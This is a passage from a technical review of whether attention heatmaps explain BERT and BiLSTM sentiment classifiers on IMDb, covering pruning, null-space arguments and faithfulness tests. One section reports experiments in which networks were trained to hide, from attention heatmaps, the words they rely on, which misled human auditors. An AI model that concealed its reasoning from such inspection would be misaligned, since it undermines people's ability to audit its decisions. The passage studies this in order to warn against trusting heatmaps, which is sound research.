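- Diagonal: each token gives its weight to the previous or next one.
- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of both.
- Block: tokens give weight to others in the same sentence, in tasks with two sentences.
- Heterogeneous: the weights depend on the text and have no fixed shape.

An image classifier trained on about 400 hand-labelled attention matrices sorted the rest. Only the heterogeneous matrices, which have irregular patterns, seemed likely to reflect much about the meaning of a text. They made up between 32% and 61% of the total, depending on the task. These figures are upper limits on the share of matrices that reflect meaning, because an irregular pattern need not do so.

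They also checked whether any heads specialised in nouns, verbs, negations and similar words. After fine-tuning on some tasks, a few heads gave such words more weight, but the weights were negligible compared with those of [CLS] and [SEP]. In the last layer of the SST-2 classifier, [CLS] gave more weight to [SEP] than to any other token. These last-layer weights from [CLS] are the ones people usually plot as a heatmap for BERT.

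Pande and colleagues classified heads by a ratio instead of by shape. They divided a head's average weight on a group of tokens by its average weight on all tokens, and counted the head as favouring that group if the ratio was reliably above 3. By this test, about 73% of heads favoured [CLS] or [SEP]. The share of attention needed to reach the threshold depends on the length of the text. With one [CLS] and one [SEP], a ratio of 3 means the two tokens together receive 24% of the attention in a sentence of 25 tokens, but only 1.2% in a review of 512. The 73% figure comes from short texts and may not hold for IMDb reviews.

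### What fine-tuning changes

Kovaleva and colleagues compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning. On every task except one about duplicate questions, the weights changed most in the last two layers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SST-2 from 49.1%, roughly chance, to 92%. A BERT that started from random parameters reached 80.5% after fine-tuning, so pretraining accounted for much of the success.

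They conclude that the last two layers contain the task-specific features. The comparison doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning also changes the values, the feed-forward networks and the output layer. Larger changes in attention may accompany the improvement without causing it.

Pande and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced attention to [SEP] in the last four layers and changed the earlier layers little. They suggest that fine-tuning makes use of previously idle heads. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) reports that the mix of pattern types hardly changed. Both results can be true, since a head can shift some weight away from [SEP] and keep the same general pattern.

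A classifier's behaviour can also change far more than its attention does. Khan and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of Laya on their questions with misplaced option names. One version followed the name 58.8% of the time, while the other, whose training included examples with misleading names, did so 10.9% of the time. Yet average attention from the markers to the names was highest in nearly the same layers in both versions (rank correlation 0.96), so comparing these averages would not have revealed the main effect of the training.

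Very little work seems to compare attention before and after fine-tuning on IMDb itself. A teaching notebook, *Exploring BERT Attention*, sets up such a comparison with a compressed six-layer BERT. It trains only the last layer and the classifier, on 2,000 reviews cut to 64 tokens, and reaches about 70% accuracy, so it provides little evidence about a properly fine-tuned encoder.

Before the notebook's network was fine-tuned to label sentiment, one head in its last layer already gave high weights to "surprisingly", "good", "really" and "enjoyed" in the sentence "The movie was surprisingly good, I really enjoyed it!" This is only one example, but it shows why highlighted sentiment words are weak evidence of what a classifier learned from IMDb. Anyone who displays a heatmap could run the same review through the network before fine-tuning and check whether the weights differ.

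### What happens when researchers remove heads

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by giving every token the same attention weight. A disabled head still passed on the average of the values, so this tests only whether its learned attention weights matter. On all seven tasks, disabling some heads raised the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points across tasks.

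These gains are small enough to be partly luck. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences, so a gain of 0.1 to 1.2 points there would mean between 1 and 10 more correct labels. With 144 heads to try, some would probably look harmful by chance. It is safer to conclude that many heads can lose their learned weights with little drop in accuracy.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of attention heads to zero. In a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. Accuracy changed by between −0.96 and +0.10 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

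They then removed heads from the whole network, starting with the least important. Their measure of importance for head $h$ was

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right| ,$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. This is gradient times input applied to a head instead of a word, and the average size of the result estimates how much the loss depends on the head. About 40% of the heads could go without a noticeable loss on the sentence-pair task, and up to 60% on SST-2, which is about 86 of the 144. Accuracy fell sharply once they removed many more.

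A head's attention pattern is a poor predictor of whether it survives such pruning. Using five random seeds, Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads and feed-forward networks from BERT on nine tasks, including SST-2, while keeping at least 90% of its performance. The correlation between a head surviving with every seed and having heterogeneous attention was only 0.015, and weighting the attention by the lengths of the vectors raised it to 0.025.

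The surviving parts also differed from run to run, with agreement between seeds of only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Prasanna and colleagues took a network made mainly of the parts that had not survived, restored its pretrained parameters and fine-tuned it again, it still reached 85% on SST-2. So two BERT classifiers with similar accuracy may need different heads, and a finding about a particular head may apply only to the copy researchers tested.

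The results for Laya suggest that newer encoders have spare heads too. Removing 40 of the 448 heads at random lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 89.0%, and removing 80 at random lowered it to 85.2%. No single head was essential, but removing the 80 that had contributed most to name-following lowered accuracy to 41.9%.

A head that can be removed without changing a label may still have helped to produce it. Kadem and Zheng point out that two heads that do the same job can both look unimportant. Suppose two heads each add −3 to the logit for a positive label on a negative review, and nothing else contributes. The probability of a positive label is then about 0.002. Removing one head raises it to about 0.05, which leaves the label negative, and removing both raises it to 0.5. A test that counts correct labels would show no effect from removing either head alone, although together they account for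 the entire prediction.

### Which heads separate positive from negative texts

Another approach ignores the attention weights and checks whether the network's internal vectors, called hidden states, separate the two labels. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, did this with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets instead of film reviews. They sorted the hidden states from each layer into two clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched positive and negative sentiment.

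For short tweets, the match was 50 to 55% in layers 1 to 9, where 50% is chance. With k-means, the most common clustering method, it rose to 76% in layer 10, 79% in layer 11 and 81% in layer 12. For long tweets, k-means stayed at 54% up to layer 11, then rose to 82% in the last layer. Within layer 11, three of the twelve heads separated short tweets at only 50 to 54%, while most of the others reached 77 to 80% by themselves. Xue and colleagues see this as a sign of redundancy.

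The early layers can hold information about sentiment despite their low figures, because clustering finds the largest differences between texts, which may concern length or topic. Sun and colleagues' classifier labelled about 89% of IMDb reviews correctly from BERT's first layer. Where the figures are high, nine heads that each separate the labels may all contain copies of the same evidence, and clustering can't show which of them the output layer relies on.

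## Whether different attention weights could give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace argue against heatmaps partly by finding other attention weights that give the same prediction. They searched for such weights in a BiLSTM, one review at a time. For transformers, a short calculation proves that such weights exist for any review that is long enough.

### One free direction in the three-word head

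The attention head gave "film", "dull" and "charming" weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Their position logits were 0, −2 and +4, so the weighted sum, which is the logit for the prediction, was 0.1. Weights of 0, 0.65 and 0.35 give the same logit, because −1.30 + 1.40 = 0.10. "Film" is the darkest word in a heatmap of the original weights but is blank in a heatmap of the alternative weights.

All the sets of weights that give the same logit lie on one line. If three units of weight move from "film", two to "dull" and one to "charming", the logit doesn't change, because the two units on "dull" lower it by 4 and the one on "charming" raises it by 4. Along this line, "film" can have any weight from 0 to 0.975 while the logit stays at 0.1.

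The three weights have to meet only two conditions, summing to 1 and giving this logit, so they can still vary in one direction. A longer text has more weights but the same two conditions.

### 447 free directions in a full-length review

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, apply the same reasoning to BERT. In BERT-base, each value vector that a head averages has 64 numbers. At most 64 such vectors can be linearly independent, so in a text with more than 64 tokens, some must be combinations of the rest. For example, if the value vector at "dull" lies exactly halfway between those at "boring" and "slow", moving weight from "dull" to the other two in equal parts leaves the head's output unchanged.

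The null space is the set of all changes to the weights whose effects on the output cancel in this way. No later layer can respond to such a change, because the head passes on exactly the same vector. For a text of $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, the null space has at least

$$n-d_v$$

dimensions, or $n-d_v-1$ if the weights must still sum to 1. A review that fills BERT's window of 512 tokens therefore leaves at least 448 directions, or 447 with the sum fixed. The average IMDb review, with 292 word pieces, leaves 228 or 227.

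The weights also cannot be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can change at least slightly in any direction, but only until one of them reaches zero. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are tiny, so most changes must be small. The exception is when other tokens' value vectors can be averaged to reproduce that token's vector. The count therefore proves that different weights exist, but not that very different ones do.

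For texts of up to 64 tokens, the head's output usually determines the attention weights. Different weights can still give the same label, because the label depends on a single logit and many different outputs can produce the same logit.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights $a$ into two parts:

$$a=a^{\parallel}+a^{\perp}.$$

The part $a^{\parallel}$ lies in the null space, so it contributes nothing to the output. The remainder, $a^{\perp}$, is called effective attention. Its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1.

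They compared raw and effective attention in pretrained BERT, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens, the two were identical. Beyond that length, the correlation between them fell as the passages got longer, as expected from the growing null space. Effective attention lacked raw attention's large peak at [SEP] in the middle layers and its peak at punctuation in the last layers. This fits the evidence that heads attend to [SEP], which has a short value vector, to add almost nothing to their output.

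In one passage about the children of soldiers, a head in layer 4 put most of its raw attention on [CLS], [SEP] and nearby words. In the effective attention, the special tokens became less prominent and a link between "make" and a "them" 48 positions away stood out. Brunner and colleagues warn against generalising from this one case.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison with BERT fine-tuned on five tasks. In the last layer, [SEP] stopped dominating the [CLS] row on every task where it had done so, except sentiment (SST-2). Attention to [CLS] stayed about the same, unlike in the example from layer 4. Sentiment is probably an exception because its inputs are short. SST-2 consists of single sentences, few of which are likely to exceed 64 tokens, so there is little or no null space to remove. Full IMDb reviews might behave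 more like the Wikipedia passages, but neither paper tested them.

Effective attention can misrepresent which label a word supports. In the three-word head, it is 0 for "film", −0.01 for "dull" and +0.02 for "charming". Multiplying these values by the position logits gives 0, +0.02 and +0.08, which add up to the correct logit of 0.1. But "dull" now appears to support the positive label, although its actual contribution was −0.50 and removing it would raise the logit.

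This happens because effective attention is the smallest set of numbers (by sum of squares) that produces the head's output from the value vectors. Every set of weights that produces the same output from those vectors therefore has the same effective attention. Effective attention can show that a peak at [SEP] had no effect on the output, but not which of these sets the network computed. The distortion should usually be milder than in this example when each value vector has 64 numbers instead of one.

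### Whether the head could compute the alternatives

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights, not how it produces them. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which have 64 numbers each in a standard head. For a text of more than 64 tokens, vectors this short cannot produce every possible matrix of scores, so the head cannot produce some of the alternative weights that would leave its output unchanged.

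They tested this on IMDb with a small one-layer transformer. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they generated 1,000 random alternative sets of valid attention weights that left the head's output the same. Every alternative would have needed longer queries and keys than the head had.

The test is weaker than it sounds because almost any random matrix would fail it, just as a random point on a page almost never falls on a given line. It shows that reachable alternatives are rare among all alternatives, but it doesn't rule them out.

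Counting gives a better idea of how much freedom remains. For a review of 512 tokens, a head's whole matrix of weights has 512 × 447 = 228,864 free directions if queries and keys are ignored. If some set of 64-number queries and keys must be able to produce the weights, the count becomes

$$64\,(512+511-64)-512\cdot 64=28{,}608 .$$

The first term is the number of directions in which the weights can vary, and the second is the number of outputs that must stay the same. The restriction removes seven eighths of these directions and leaves tens of thousands.

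The answer changes again for the [CLS] row of the last layer, which is the row people usually plot:

| What may change | What must stay the same | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| One head's [CLS] weights, in any way | The head's output at [CLS] | 447 |
| One head's [CLS] query, with the trained keys | The head's output at [CLS] | 0 |
| The [CLS] queries of all 12 heads, with the trained keys | The logit only | 767 |

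*Last layer of BERT-base, for one review of 512 tokens. The counts assume that no condition is redundant.*

With the trained keys, a [CLS] query has 64 numbers to adjust and 64 outputs to preserve, so it has no freedom left. In this case, Bhardwaj and colleagues are right that the null space greatly exaggerates the range of attention weights the head could produce. But a person looking at a heatmap wants to know about the label, and if only the logit has to stay the same, the query keeps nearly all of its freedom.

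Short queries and keys also do not limit a head to a few simple patterns. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) proves that a head with fixed parameters can, given a suitable input, approximate any attention matrix with few non-zero weights per row and column. The query and key vectors need to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. However, the proof needs more than 600 numbers per vector for 512 tokens, so it gives no guarantee for BERT's 64. It also works by changing the input, which would normally change the value vectors too.

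### Designing a classifier with unique weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose two changes to the network. The first shortens the queries and keys, which makes it harder for the network to produce alternative attention weights. The second lengthens the value vectors from 64 to 512 numbers and adds the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. If the value vectors are independent of each other, the second change leaves no null space for texts of up to 512 tokens. In their IMDb classifier, it left none for texts of up to about 380 tokens.

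| Length of queries and keys | 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard values (64 numbers) | 88.4% | 88.8% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Long values (512 numbers) | 88.8% | 88.4% | 87.7% | 82.5% |

*Accuracy on IMDb of a one-layer transformer trained from scratch.*

Making the weights unique did not reduce accuracy here, and queries and keys of the usual length, 64, did worse than those of length 1. Results on nine other datasets were similar. But the best of these accuracies only match that of the linear word-based classifier of 2011. A small network trained on IMDb alone may overfit with longer queries and keys, and pretrained BERT might lose accuracy if its queries and keys were each cut to a single number.

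A heatmap can be unfaithful even if only one set of attention weights could give the prediction. In the three-word head, "film" would contribute nothing to the label even if its weight of 0.60 were the only one possible.

### Efficient attention

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to get unique weights without changing the classifier. Like Brunner and colleagues, they remove the part of the weights that has no effect, but only where doing so keeps the sum at 1. In the three-word head, the resulting weights, which they call efficient attention, are about 0.35 for "film", 0.41 for "dull" and 0.23 for "charming", whether the starting weights are the original ones or 0, 0.65 and 0.35.

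They argue that efficient attention is always a proper set of weights, with no negative entries, and is therefore easier to interpret. The three-word head is a counterexample. If the weights are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, the efficient attention is about 0.22, −0.11 and 0.88. These numbers sum to 1 and give the right logit, but "dull" has a negative weight, so the proof must contain an error.

The paper's experiments used the older type of network with a single attention layer, and IMDb was one of four datasets. Replacing the weights with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, as expected from the mathematics. The typical difference on IMDb was 0.02, which the paper attributes to rounding.

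They also tried to show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions by replacing every weight $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$. The predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.18 on average, depending on the dataset. But in a review of 179 tokens, the new weights add up to 178 instead of 1. We can learn little about the differences between realistic heatmaps from such an extreme change.

Like effective attention, efficient attention is unique because it depends only on the output and the vectors being averaged, so all weights that give the same output have the same efficient attention. Of all the sets of numbers that sum to 1 and give that output, it is the closest to uniform. This probably explains why Naim and Asher found their efficient weights to be fairly even. It also means that a heatmap of efficient attention can still shade a word like "film", which contributes nothing.

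### From one review to every possible input

The null space is defined for each review separately, but a trained head uses the same parameters for every review. About 94,000 independent numbers determine how a head in BERT-base turns its input vectors into scores. To preserve the head's output at every position of a 512-token review, these numbers must satisfy 32,768 conditions. By this rough count, three full-length reviews impose enough conditions to fix all of these numbers.

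*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) is a theoretical study of simplified networks that consist only of single-head attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward parts. If two such networks use softmax attention and compute the same function, they almost always compute the same scores in every layer, and therefore the same weights. The exceptions are special cases, such as a layer that makes all the token vectors identical. Later layers then average identical vectors, so any weights give the same output.

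*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that heads in the same layer with different score matrices cannot replicate one another or cancel out, so the layer's overall function is enough to tell them apart.

These results contradict the idea that attention weights are arbitrary in general. But they apply only when two networks agree exactly on all possible inputs. Konda also shows that later layers can leave extremely faint traces in the output. One way to detect a layer's scores is to take derivatives of the network's output at an all-zero input. Third derivatives reveal the scores in a one-layer network, but the last layer of a four-layer network shows up only in the 55th. Two networks could therefore differ a lot in their later attention while producing almost the same outputs.

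Attention weights can vary even more in sentiment classifiers without changing the prediction, because only the labels of film reviews need to match. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced every attention matrix in pretrained encoders with a constant one, the average of that head's matrices over many texts. They left the encoders otherwise unchanged and trained a new classifier on top. On SST-2, the accuracy of RoBERTa-base fell from 91% to 87%, compared with 80% when the heads produced no output. Over six models and six tasks, the average loss was 8% of the original score.

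With constant matrices, a heatmap would shade the same positions in every text, regardless of the words. Attention that responds to the text therefore adds only a few points of accuracy on SST-2. However, the stronger models lost more accuracy, and the experiment did not include fine-tuned encoders, which may rely on attention differently.

### Networks trained to hide the words they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a BiLSTM to compute different attention weights and still make nearly the same predictions. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for attending to chosen words that were needed for the task, so that the networks would appear to ignore those words in a heatmap.

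In one task, sentiment classification, each input combined a sentence from a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The penalty applied to the words of the review, without which a network could only guess the sentiment.

| Network | Accuracy without the review sentence | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention to the review | With the penalty: accuracy, attention to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
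| Attention over single words | 48.9% | 70.7%, 48.4% | 48.4%, 8.7% |
| BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 61.0%, 0.07% |
| BERT | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.6%, under 0.001% |

*For BERT, attention is the average over heads of the weights from [CLS].*

When training penalised attention to the review, the simplest network lost all its accuracy, the BiLSTM lost 16 points, and BERT lost almost none. For BERT, penalising the head with the most attention to the review, instead of the average across heads, gave nearly the same accuracy (90.2%). An auditor who checked these heads one by one would therefore have found no sign of the words that determined the label.

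The penalty lowered accuracy less on most of the other tasks. A BiLSTM that classified people as surgeons or physicians from short biographies gave half of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". With the penalty, it gave them less than 0.01%, and its accuracy stayed at about 96%. Removing those words from the biographies lowered accuracy to 93%, so the penalised network was evidently still using them.

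Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways networks got around the penalty. A BiLSTM can copy a word's information into neighbouring hidden states. When Pruthi and colleagues zeroed the attention on pronouns in a network that identified gender, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A network without context can't copy information this way, but it can make the vectors of the penalised words longer, so that a small weight has a large effect. A heatmap corrected for vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues propose, might expose the longer vectors but would miss the copying. Pruthi and colleagues do not trace how BERT got around the penalty.

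The resulting heatmaps also misled people. Three graduate students judged whether gender had influenced the prediction, using 50 biographies for each type of heatmap. They answered yes 66% of the time with ordinary attention and never with the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heatmaps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4). Heatmaps from weights trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because they mostly highlighted a single uninformative word. Three people is a very small sample, but a gap between 66% and zero is hard to attribute to chance.

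These experiments are a good reason to distrust a heatmap from someone with a motive to hide what a classifier uses. They matter less to a developer who trained a classifier normally, because normal training does not reward hiding this information.

### What ordinary training produces

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied small transformers that nobody had trained to hide anything. The models had to continue strings of nested brackets, such as "[ ]". Choosing the right closing bracket requires knowing the last unmatched opening bracket, so one might expect attention to focus on that bracket.

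Two-layer networks that process sequences of brackets have been proved able to make correct predictions with different attention weights. The effects of a matched pair such as "( )" must cancel, so that the pair does not disturb later predictions. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every earlier bracket the same weight. Networks with attention fixed to this uniform pattern reached over 99% accuracy.

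The theory does not determine which attention patterns training favours, so the researchers trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points. Every network got at least 97% of the closing brackets right, but most of the attention patterns did not point to the unmatched bracket. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention matrices of two networks was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it passed on only the type and depth of each bracket, the difference fell to 0.24. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the many ways two layers can divide the computation.

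Wen and colleagues also show that inspecting any other single component can mislead. They start from a large transformer with random weights and set some of the weights to zero. With high probability, this can produce two networks that compute different functions but have identical values in any one weight matrix chosen beforehand. One can't tell from that matrix which function the network computes, and the same caution applies to a heatmap of one head in BERT.

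Language models also vary, though less than the bracket networks. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies each of several small GPT-like models, changing only the random seed. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention in the same layer of another copy. In a model with eight layers, the average cosine similarity (where 1 means identical patterns) was about 1.0 in an early layer and 0.70 in a middle one. Similarity fell as texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so it may be lower still for reviews of several hundred. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, made the heads much more similar across copies.

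Different copies of a model can also learn the same function in different places. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that track the previous word appeared at about the same point in training in different copies of a language model, but not in the same positions. Heatmaps of the head at a given position can therefore look very different in two copies that contain much the same heads overall.

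Attention weights should vary less than this in IMDb classifiers based on BERT, because these classifiers normally start from the same pretrained parameters and fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers. However, those are also the layers that people usually plot.

### Whether the mere possibility matters

Naim and Asher hold that attention explains a prediction faithfully only if different weights would have led to a different prediction. The null space seems to rule this out, since hundreds of changes to the weights have no effect.

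But whether different weights give the same prediction depends on how the weights change. In the three-word head, moving a weight of 0.1 from "charming" to "dull" changes the logit from 0.1 to −0.5 and flips the label, while moving weight along the free line leaves the logit unchanged. Someone who sees "waste" shaded in a heatmap usually wants to know whether the label would change if that word had counted for much less. The number of free directions doesn't answer this, so a researcher has to make the change and run the classifier.

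Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply for BiLSTMs applies to transformers too: other weights would have worked, but the network did compute the displayed ones.

Differences between ordinary training runs are stronger evidence, because each run produces a classifier that someone might use. If ten copies of BERT gave a review the same label but their heatmaps highlighted different words, a heatmap from one copy could at most explain that copy's prediction, not show which words are best for classifying film reviews. On IMDb, BiLSTMs trained without an incentive to differ had very similar attention weights. There seems to be no comparable measurement for BERT on IMDb, although fine-tuning a few copies with different seeds and comparing their heatmaps would take little compute.

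## Whether tests of faithfulness measure what drives a prediction

Critics of attention cite its low correlation with gradients, and supporters of corrected scores cite deletion curves. Neither test checks a heatmap against the words a trained network relied on, because nobody knows which words those are in an ordinary review. Each test measures a property that a faithful heatmap should have, so a bad result can come from a flaw in the heatmap or in the test.

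### Agreement with other methods

Jain and Wallace treated the weak correlation between attention's rankings and those of gradients and leave-one-out as evidence against attention. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked how well other methods agree with one another. They trained the same kind of BiLSTM on IMDb, fine-tuned DistilBERT, and ranked the words of 500 test reviews by several methods. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout and took the scores from the last layer's [CLS] row.

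| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |

*Average Kendall's $\tau$ on IMDb reviews of up to 240 tokens.*

In the BiLSTM, the three attribution methods agree fairly well with each other, but attention agrees with none of them, so it probably measures something different. Jain and Wallace tested this kind of network, so their correlations are still some evidence of that difference.

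In DistilBERT, the explanation methods agree little with one another, and attention rollout agrees better with each attribution method than the attribution methods agree with each other. If agreement were the standard, attention would be the best explanation of DistilBERT, which nobody in this dispute believes. DistilBERT also barely needed its learned attention, since a version with uniform weights reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 89.0% with learned weights. A low correlation with attribution scores is therefore no evidence against attention in particular in a transformer.

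Agreement between methods also depends on the set-up. Jukić and colleagues measured a $\tau$ of 0.28 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in a BiLSTM trained on IMDb, whereas Neely and colleagues measured 0.73 for the same two methods, architecture and dataset. High agreement can also be uninformative. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients reached 0.94 in the BiLSTM, but Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients, so the two would share many mistakes.

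In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) add that heatmaps can look alike even when their rankings are uncorrelated. For one sentence from a film review, nearly every method highlighted "technically", yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, because several rankings may summarise the same model equally well.

They suggest that people check whether an explanation fits human intuition about the task. This would replace a weak test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, which is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement.

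### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests change the text and run the classifier again, so they don't need a second method. The best-known scores of this kind come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Its film reviews come from Pang and Lee's older collection of 2,000 reviews, not from the 2011 IMDb dataset.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a given label for review $x$, let $r$ be the words that a heatmap marks as important, and let $x\setminus r$ be the rest of the review. In the form that Kamp and colleagues use, following ERASER, the two scores are

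$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r).$$

Suppose a review reads "The jokes are stale and the evening was a waste", and a heatmap marks "stale" and "waste". The probabilities are made up:

| Text the classifier receives | Probability of a negative label |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.95 |
| The review without "stale" and "waste" | 0.60 |
| Only "stale" and "waste" | 0.90 |
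| Only "jokes" and "evening" | 0.55 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good heatmap should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency, because a sufficiency score near zero means that the marked words alone are enough to produce nearly the same prediction.

The two scores can conflict. If the review also called the film awful, deleting "stale" and "waste" might lower the probability only to 0.94. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.01, although the classifier may well have used both words. A low comprehensiveness score can result from a repetitive review as well as from a bad heatmap.

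Kamp and colleagues argue that sufficiency mainly reflects the effect of the unmarked words. If those words help the classifier, the score rises, and if they interfere with the marked words, it can fall below zero. A heatmap that correctly marks the few most important words can therefore score badly when the classifier also uses many small clues.

### Reviews with words cut out

Nobody would write "Stale waste" as a review, and the text is out-of-distribution, meaning that the classifier saw nothing like it in training. If the probability changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) credit a 2021 paper by Hase, Xie and Bansal with showing that deletion tests do not separate these two causes. The same problem affects the scores reported for *Contrast-CAT* and Serrano and Smith's count of flipped labels, though Serrano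 and Smith removed vectors instead of words.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, demonstrate the problem with an extreme case. They replaced every token of a text with RoBERTa's mask token, so that only its length remained. A classifier should then predict the more common label, but RoBERTa models fine-tuned in the usual way did worse than that. Pretraining masks roughly 15% of the tokens in a text and ordinary fine-tuning masks none, whereas deletion tests may mask up to 100%.

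(On IMDb, accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a classifier that gives every masked review the same label still scores 50%.)

There is no reason to expect every deletion to do the same damage, so comparisons between heatmaps may be unfair. One method may remove adjectives while another removes full stops and function words. Raw attention in BERT often favours punctuation, so its deletions may damage the text differently from those of a gradient method. Kamp and colleagues found that deleting words and masking them gave similar sufficiency scores in four transformers. This is mildly reassuring, though both operations may do similar damage.

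### Retraining after each deletion

One remedy is to train a new classifier on the damaged reviews, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues introduced this for images in 2019. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a classifier and rank the words of every review by the method under test.
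2. Mask the top 10% of the words in each review.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked reviews and record its performance.
4. Rank the remaining words using the new classifier, mask the next 10%, and repeat until every word is masked.

The new ranking in step 4 accounts for words that carry similar information. If a review contains "awful" and "waste" and the first round masks only "awful", the new classifier can still learn from "waste". A faithful method should now rank "waste" highly, so the next round masks it. The original procedure ranks the words only once and may never mask "waste". On artificial data with four informative features out of 16, repeated ranking removed those four in the correct order, but a single ranking did not.

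The result is a curve of performance against the share $m$ of masked words. If $p(m)$ is the curve for the method and $b(m)$ is the curve for masking words at random, the final score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(m)-p(m)\big)\,dm}{\int_0^1 \big(b(m)-b(1)\big)\,dm}.$$

A method that does no better than random masking scores 0. A method whose first deletions destroyed all the usable evidence would score 100%.

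| Method | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8% (26.4 to 34.8) | not tested |
| Gradient norm | 3.1% (−0.2 to 5.5) | 25.4% (23.4 to 28.5) |
| Gradient times input | 28.4% (27.5 to 29.4) | 16.9% (13.9 to 18.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5% (31.5 to 33.4) | 35.1% (33.4 to 37.5) |

*Scores on IMDb, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.*

For the BiLSTM, attention does about as well as integrated gradients and far better than the gradient norm. It also scores almost the same as gradient times input, which is closely related to the measure Jain and Wallace compared with attention. They found a modest correlation between attention and that measure on IMDb ($\tau$ = 0.37). Since rankings of these two types are about equally good at finding words that matter here, a modest correlation between them does not show that attention is the worse one.

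This is probably the best result for raw attention on IMDb, but it does not carry over to other tasks. On single sentences from film reviews, attention scored 15.7% and integrated gradients 37.8%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored 36.5% and integrated gradients −13.9%, which is worse than random. Madsen and colleagues conclude that developers need to test each method on their own task and model. They gave no attention score for RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to combine its many attention heads into one ranking.

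Retraining is poorly suited to explaining a particular label, because the classifiers that produce the curve are not the one that labelled the review. The score describes how well a method suits a type of network trained on a task, and a single heatmap could be wrong even if the method scores well.

The masks can also leak the label. If "bad" is masked wherever it supports a negative label, the reviews in which "bad" remains are mostly positive, and the new classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. Computing time is another limit, since each method needs about ten rounds of training for every random seed.

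### Training the classifier to accept masked words

The other remedy changes the classifier before testing. Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half of the texts were intact and each of the others had a random share of its tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Researchers can then run the same repeated masking test on the finished classifier without retraining it, so the test applies to the model that makes the predictions.

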